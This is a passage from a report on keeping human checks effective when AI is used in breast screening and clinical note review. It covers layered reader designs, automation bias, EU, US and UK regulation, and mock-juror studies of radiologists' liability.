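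Planted cases show whether readers would notice a cancer that the AI missed, but not how many such cancers there are or whether a new X-ray machine has made the AI worse. The collection also contains only cancers that somebody eventually found. The service can test the AI itself by running the whole collection through it after every update, which takes none of the readers' time.

Readers may also recognise planted cases. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, note that some inserted weapons look artificial, which could undermine the test. Using a complete old mammogram avoids crude editing, but it may still stand out if it comes from an older machine or lacks earlier images for comparison. If planted cases make readers more alert, good results are evidence only about a service that keeps planting them.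 The software must also remove each planted case before anyone sends a letter.

Some of this testing should happen before a hospital buys the AI. In Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings*, the researcher Rayo argues for measuring people and AI together on a range of challenging cases.

### A design for a screening unit

These measures could work together in a service that screens 62,000 women a year and has 29% fewer readers than it needs for full double reading. No trial has tested this exact combination, and the thresholds below are starting points for a service to adjust to its own figures.

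One person reads each woman's images without seeing any AI output. A second person, also without AI output, reads the 30% of images with the highest AI scores and a random tenth of the rest. That takes about 85,000 readings, which fits within the 88,000 that the reduced staff can do. Once the readers have decided, the software shows the arbitrator any high-scoring area that they did not flag. If the arbitrator dismisses one of the very highest scores, the woman still gets a further scan.

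| Layer | What it catches | What could defeat it together with another layer | What would restore a human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader | Most visible cancers | A poor image or very faint tumour, which the AI may also miss | Readers find 15 percentage points fewer planted cancers than before the AI arrived: everyone gets two readers |
| Second reader | The first reader's misses | A fault that lowers AI scores, which cancels second readings and alerts together | The share of low scores rises by five points in a week, or second readers find two missed cancers in a year in the random tenth: everyone gets two readers |
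| AI alert | Cancers that the readers overlooked | The same fault, or so many false alarms that the arbitrator stops taking alerts seriously | The AI detects fewer known cancers after an update: everyone gets two readers until the supplier fixes it |
| Arbitrator and further scan | False alarms, and some cancers that don't show clearly on a mammogram | A tumour too faint for the arbitrator and with a score too low for a scan | More than one in 20 dismissed alerts turns out to be cancer: a second arbitrator reviews them |

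The 15-point rule assumes about 100 planted readings a year (seven for each of 14 readers) and the same number before the AI is introduced. With fewer readings, chance alone would often trigger the rule.

About 39,000 women would have one human reader. At the Norwegian rate, two readers would find about six cancers a year among them. If the second reader contributed 12% of those, as in the Dutch data, the service would miss less than one cancer a year by using one reader. The second reader's share might be higher because these cancers are hard to see, but even if it were a third, the service would miss only two a year. The alerts would probably find more than two, although in different women. The service would also return to full double reading if interval cancers among women with one reader rose by half, though this check would be slower.

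The staffing floor is 14 readers. If the AI stopped working, they would have to do about 750 more readings a week, or up to an hour each, to give everyone a second reader. They could keep this up for some weeks. With fewer than 14 readers, the service would not have enough staff for normal weeks or the spare hour for an emergency.

### A design for note review

A group of clinics like Penda's starts with less human redundancy, so its design has to add some. A nurse takes the patient's temperature and pulse and asks about allergies, without relying on the clinician's notes. The clinician records the findings, a diagnosis and a plan. The model first gives its own assessment from the findings alone, then compares it with the clinician's plan. It interrupts only for serious problems, and each alert points to the line in the notes that caused it. If the clinician rejects a serious alert, a senior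 colleague decides by phone before the patient leaves.

Warnings can also help when the model itself is wrong. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice on three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light showing how three models from other families rated its answer. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. The trial can't show which addition helped, and the traffic light would stay green for any error that all the models shared.

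| Layer | What it catches | What could defeat it together with another layer | What would restore a human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician and nurse | Most problems, including those visible only in person | A fact that neither records, which the AI and the pharmacist will also lack | A second clinician finds more errors in re-examined patients than before the AI arrived: seniors join more visits |
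| AI review | Missing measurements, wrong doses and conflicts with guidelines | An error that the model shares with the clinician, or with the AI that drafted the note | Physicians find more serious errors in notes that the AI passed: a senior reads all notes of that type |
| Senior colleague | Correct alerts that the clinician rejected | An incomplete note, or a day too busy for calls | Seniors uphold more than half of the rejected alerts: they review every serious alert, not only rejected ones |
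| Pharmacist | Unsafe prescriptions | An unrecorded allergy, or the belief that the AI has already checked | A dangerous error appears among sampled repeat prescriptions: pharmacists check all of them again |

Pharmacists check every new prescription without seeing the AI's rating and ask the patient about allergies again. To save time, they check only one in five repeat prescriptions that the AI has passed. Their queue also includes planted prescriptions with errors that the AI missed. The software withdraws these prescriptions before anyone dispenses the drug.

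Sampling works much better here than in mammography because errors are common. At the 34% rate of treatment errors in Penda's green-rated visits, about 30 notes would contain ten errors. To catch what the notes leave out, a second clinician also examines ten patients a week right after their visit, before reading the first clinician's plan. Three months of these checks would cover 130 patients, enough to estimate the error rate to within about nine percentage points.

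The senior colleague is the most expensive part. At Penda, 20% of visits after coaching ended with an unresolved red alert. If the same share led to a call, a clinic with 100 patients a day would make 20 calls, which at five minutes each would take 100 minutes of a senior's time. Several clinics could share one senior, who would also take calls when the model is offline.

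## What do regulators and courts require of the human check?

Hospitals mostly decide for themselves whether to keep their checks independent, plant test cancers and hold enough staff in reserve. European, American and British rules for medical AI mainly address whether a clinician can understand and overrule the software. The hospital or screening programme usually decides how many clinicians look at a case. Courts get involved only after a patient is harmed, but fear of a lawsuit can affect how radiologists read scans long before any harm occurs.

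### Europe: someone able to overrule the machine

The EU's AI Act treats medical AI as high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess the product, as it does for most software that helps with diagnosis or treatment. Under the human oversight rule (European Commission, *Article 14*), companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and overrule its output, and stop the system. The company must also enable them "to remain aware" of automation bias.

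Awareness is a modest aim, since even doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI reasoned less accurately after faulty advice.

Article 14 requires two people only when a system identifies someone remotely, for example by their face. Both must be competent and must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border work. Lawmakers could therefore have required human redundancy in medicine but chose not to. One overseer appears to be enough there, and the article doesn't clearly require anyone to look at every patient's images.

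Hospitals also have duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*, which requires them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A regulator might interpret "support" to include enough time and colleagues, but the article sets no minimum staffing. The original act also required organisations to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires them only to take measures to support such learning.

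The duties in Articles 14 and 26 don't yet apply to medical devices. The Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July 2026 according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026), postponed them by a year to 2 August 2028. Even after the rules apply, companies can keep selling a model that was already on the market without meeting them, unless they change its design significantly. That could discourage a safer redesign, such as hiding the AI's marks until the reader has decided. Many products may lose the exemption anyway, since the company in the German PRAIM study updated its AI models three times in 20 months.

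Medical devices might still leave the scheme. The European Commission proposed in December 2025 to exempt them from most of the act, but Parliament and the Council rejected this in May 2026, according to Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences*. A separate revision of device law could make device rules the main framework, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026). Germany's TÜV association warned of such an exit in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), though its members are testing companies with an interest in strict rules. The European Parliament is due to vote on the revision in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

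Until the AI Act's duties apply, companies need only satisfy existing device law. Under that law, Vara obtained its clearance to report clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist, so the law evidently doesn't require a person to read every image.

### The United States: advice a clinician can check

American law uses the clinician's judgement to decide which software needs regulating at all. Since 2016, some decision-support software has been exempt from device regulation. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current, non-binding interpretation of the exemption. As transcribed in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), it lists four conditions:

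- The software doesn't analyse medical images or signals such as a heart tracing.
- It works with medical information about the patient or with general medical knowledge.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing their judgement.
- It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

Mammography AI fails the first condition, so the FDA regulates it as a device. A tool like Penda's AI Consult, which works from notes and single measurements, might be exempt for some uses. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules for software that drafts a diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings, if it doesn't analyse the image itself.

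For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that companies explain in plain language how they developed and tested the software. The output should also flag missing or unexpected patient information. Software for urgent decisions can't qualify because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the advice. The FDA also warns that automation bias increases under time pressure.

A company can meet this condition by providing a clear explanation, even if a busy doctor never opens it. The explanation may also mislead a doctor who does open it, as happened to the dermatology physicians who gave up correct answers when the sources the model had selected seemed to support its wrong ones.

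The 2026 guidance also relaxed the FDA's 2022 position that software giving one specific recommendation is a device. The agency now says it won't enforce device rules for such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental. But a list of options at least reminds a doctor that there are alternatives, and whether only one is appropriate may be exactly what the doctor needs to check.

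### Britain: product, hospital and programme

England has two safety standards for health software, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use it. They require each organisation, supervised by a qualified clinician, to list the ways the software could contribute to harm and decide how to control them. A hospital replacing a second reader with AI should therefore consider whether the remaining reader might search less carefully, or miss the same cancers as the AI. These standards come closer than Article 14 to protecting the whole safety net. But the hospital chooses its own controls and could choose a weak one, such as reminding staff to stay alert.

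The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates devices, judging whether each is safe and performs as claimed for its stated use, but doesn't decide how many readers a screening service employs. The agency has explored difficult regulatory questions with a few AI products in its AI Airlock programme. The MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), published in September, makes recommendations for a future framework, but these don't change the law by themselves.

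The UK National Screening Committee gives the second reader more direct protection, because it advises on major changes to screening programmes. The *Interim guidance on incorporating artificial intelligence into the NHS Breast Screening Programme* (2021), since withdrawn, explains this role. In *More work to do before we know if AI is safe* (2021), the committee says it weighs the benefit to large populations against the potential harm to individuals. It commissioned a review of the evidence on replacing a human reader and decided that the evidence was not yet good enough.

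*Use of artificial intelligence for mammographic image analysis in breast cancer screening* (Freeman, Geppert and colleagues, 2022) is that review. In a related BMJ paper, the team reported that 34 of 36 AI systems were less accurate than a single radiologist, and all 36 were less accurate than two or more radiologists deciding together. Those systems are now old, and the Swedish and London results are much better. But the committee was right to ask for evidence about the whole programme, which a device approval doesn't provide. EDITH is now collecting that evidence.

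### Which programmes require two readers?

Germany has a binding rule that requires the human check, while many programmes elsewhere rely on guidelines or custom, which they can change without a new law.

| Programme or guideline | Human readers | Change for AI |
|---|---|---|
| England | Two, under NHS guidance | One for many women in the EDITH trial |
| Germany | Two doctors reading independently, under binding screening rules | Both remained in PRAIM; Vara's clearance doesn't itself change the rule |
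| European Commission guidelines | Two preferred, but not binding | AI suggested as support for two readers, not for one |
| New Italian guidelines | Two, except where AI selects images for one | AI triage suggested; outright replacement of the second reader advised against |
| Capital Region of Denmark | Two before AI | One for about 70% of mammograms since AI triage began in 2021 |
| Capio Sankt Göran, Stockholm | Two before AI | One, plus AI, since 2023 |
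| United States | One qualified physician, under federal law | No second reader to remove |

American rules also require much less practice. A physician must read at least 960 mammograms every two years, an average of 480 a year, which is about a tenth of the English minimum. So an American clinic that adds AI starts with less redundancy and perhaps a less practised reader.

Programmes in Denmark and Stockholm gave up the second reader for most or all women without any change in device law. That isn't necessarily a failure of regulation, because a permanent legal requirement for two readers would prevent a short-staffed service from using the approach that worked in MASAI. But a programme that drops its two-reader requirement loses the main rule that kept a second person in practice, and no device rule sets a minimum staffing level in its place.

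### Is a vigilant clinician enough?

In *The Limits of Clinician Vigilance as an AI Safety Bulwark* (2024), Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter argue that health care relies too heavily on clinicians to catch AI's mistakes. The experiments on complacency suggest that people are poor at staying watchful over a system that is usually right. Careful checking also uses the time the AI was supposed to save.

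A clinician who signs 30 AI-drafted notes a day, each with 20 sentences, has 600 sentences to check. At the 1.5% error rate found in one evaluation, about nine of them will contain something the consultation didn't support. Spending five seconds on each sentence would take 50 minutes, which may be most of the time the drafts saved. A clinician who skims instead will still sign every note, so a rule that requires a signature can be met without a careful check.

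The usual reply is that patients still need a responsible clinician. In *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), five radiology societies hold that ultimate responsibility for AI lies with its human designers and operators, and that people understand context and can recognise when an output doesn't suit a patient. For example, a doctor may know that a patient can't tolerate a test or doesn't want treatment. Someone also has to explain the decision and answer for it if it goes wrong.

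These are good reasons to keep a clinician in charge, but they don't show that the clinician will notice a rare error. Brady and colleagues warn that automation bias may get worse when radiologists are tired or short-staffed. Hospitals can reconcile the two positions by separating accountability from detection. For example, a surgeon is responsible for an operation, but nurses still count the swabs because being responsible doesn't ensure that the surgeon will notice one left inside the patient.

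Making someone responsible can hide a weak system. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. A lone reader with an AI and an impossible workload fits that description. Responsibility alone also does little for accuracy. In the Chinese experiment described earlier, doctors did no better when told they were fully responsible, although reminders at the moment of disagreement seemed to help.

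### What mock jurors thought

Michael Bernstein, the psychologist who led the experiment with false AI results on chest X-rays, has also studied how people judge radiologists who miss a diagnosis. For *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), his team asked more than 1,300 American adults to imagine they were jurors. Each read about a patient suing a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The table shows how many sided with the patient.

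| | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist had no AI | 56% | 65% |
| AI also missed it | 50% | 64% |
| AI had flagged it | 73% | 79% |

A radiologist who missed a finding looked clearly worse if an AI had flagged it. If the AI had missed it too, the result was not significantly different from having no AI, so the AI's mistake gave the radiologist little protection.

In the AJMC interview *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein suggested that people may overestimate AI's accuracy. Participants who learned the AI's error rate were more sympathetic to a radiologist who had wrongly disagreed with it. This correction is reasonable, because a juror who sees only the AI's one correct flag doesn't know how many false flags the radiologist correctly dismissed.

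In a later experiment, the radiologist either read the images once, after seeing the AI's result, or read them first without AI and then again with it. Participants were significantly more likely to side with the patient when the radiologist read the images only once. Bernstein told AJMC that reading twice takes longer but should reduce liability, and that each practice must weigh the two.

The legal incentive here happens to favour a safer design, because the first reading preserves an opinion that the AI hasn't influenced. But the radiologist missed the abnormality either way, so jurors were rewarding a careful process that hadn't helped this patient. A second reading by the same radiologist also doesn't replace a second reader, because a radiologist who finds a tumour hard to see may well miss it again.

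Another limitation is that the online participants read a short description, whereas a real jury hears expert witnesses and discusses the case. Most malpractice claims never reach a jury. In England, a judge decides such cases and normally asks whether a responsible body of doctors would have supported what the defendant did, and the NHS usually pays any compensation. An English reader who follows a national protocol therefore has less to fear than the American results suggest.

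### Deferring to the AI, or testing too much

A radiologist who fears a lawsuit is usually safer agreeing with an AI's warning. A healthy patient who has unnecessary tests probably won't sue, but if the radiologist dismisses the warning and the patient has cancer, the AI's mark becomes evidence against the radiologist. The earlier chest X-ray experiment fits this, because radiologists agreed with false warnings more often when they thought the AI's result would stay on file.

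If the arbitrators in the London arbitration study had recalled every woman whose AI flag they dismissed, the recall rate would have risen from about 4% to about 9%. Most of the additional women would have had unnecessary tests, and the clinics would have had less time for those with cancer.

The legal pressure to agree with the AI is weaker when it finds nothing. The mock jurors were not significantly more lenient when the AI had also missed the abnormality, so relying on a "normal" result gives a radiologist little legal protection. Liability may therefore push radiologists to accept false warnings more than to ignore their own suspicions.

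Treatment decisions may be different. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer had about 2,000 mock jurors judge a doctor who had chosen a drug dose after receiving AI advice. When the AI recommended standard care, accepting the advice lowered the doctor's risk of liability. When it recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice gave no similar protection. A doctor whose AI recommends standard care therefore has a legal reason to follow it, even if the doctor rightly thinks the patient needs unusual treatment.

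Liability also complicates monitoring, because readers have a reason to overrule the AI less if a service's record of how often they do so can appear in court. American law already keeps some quality-review records confidential, and a service could protect its audits this way. Hiding the AI's original mark would be harder to defend, because an injured patient may need that mark to show what went wrong.

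Sharing liability could ease the pressure on individual readers. Brady and colleagues expect that liability may extend to the AI's developer and to the organisation that introduced it. In the EU, new product liability rules treat software as a product from 9 December 2026, so a patient injured by defective software can claim against the manufacturer without proving negligence. If hospitals were also liable for how they arrange the work, a hospital that had removed its second reader would have to justify that decision, and the remaining reader would not have to answer alone for a cancer that the AI had also missed.
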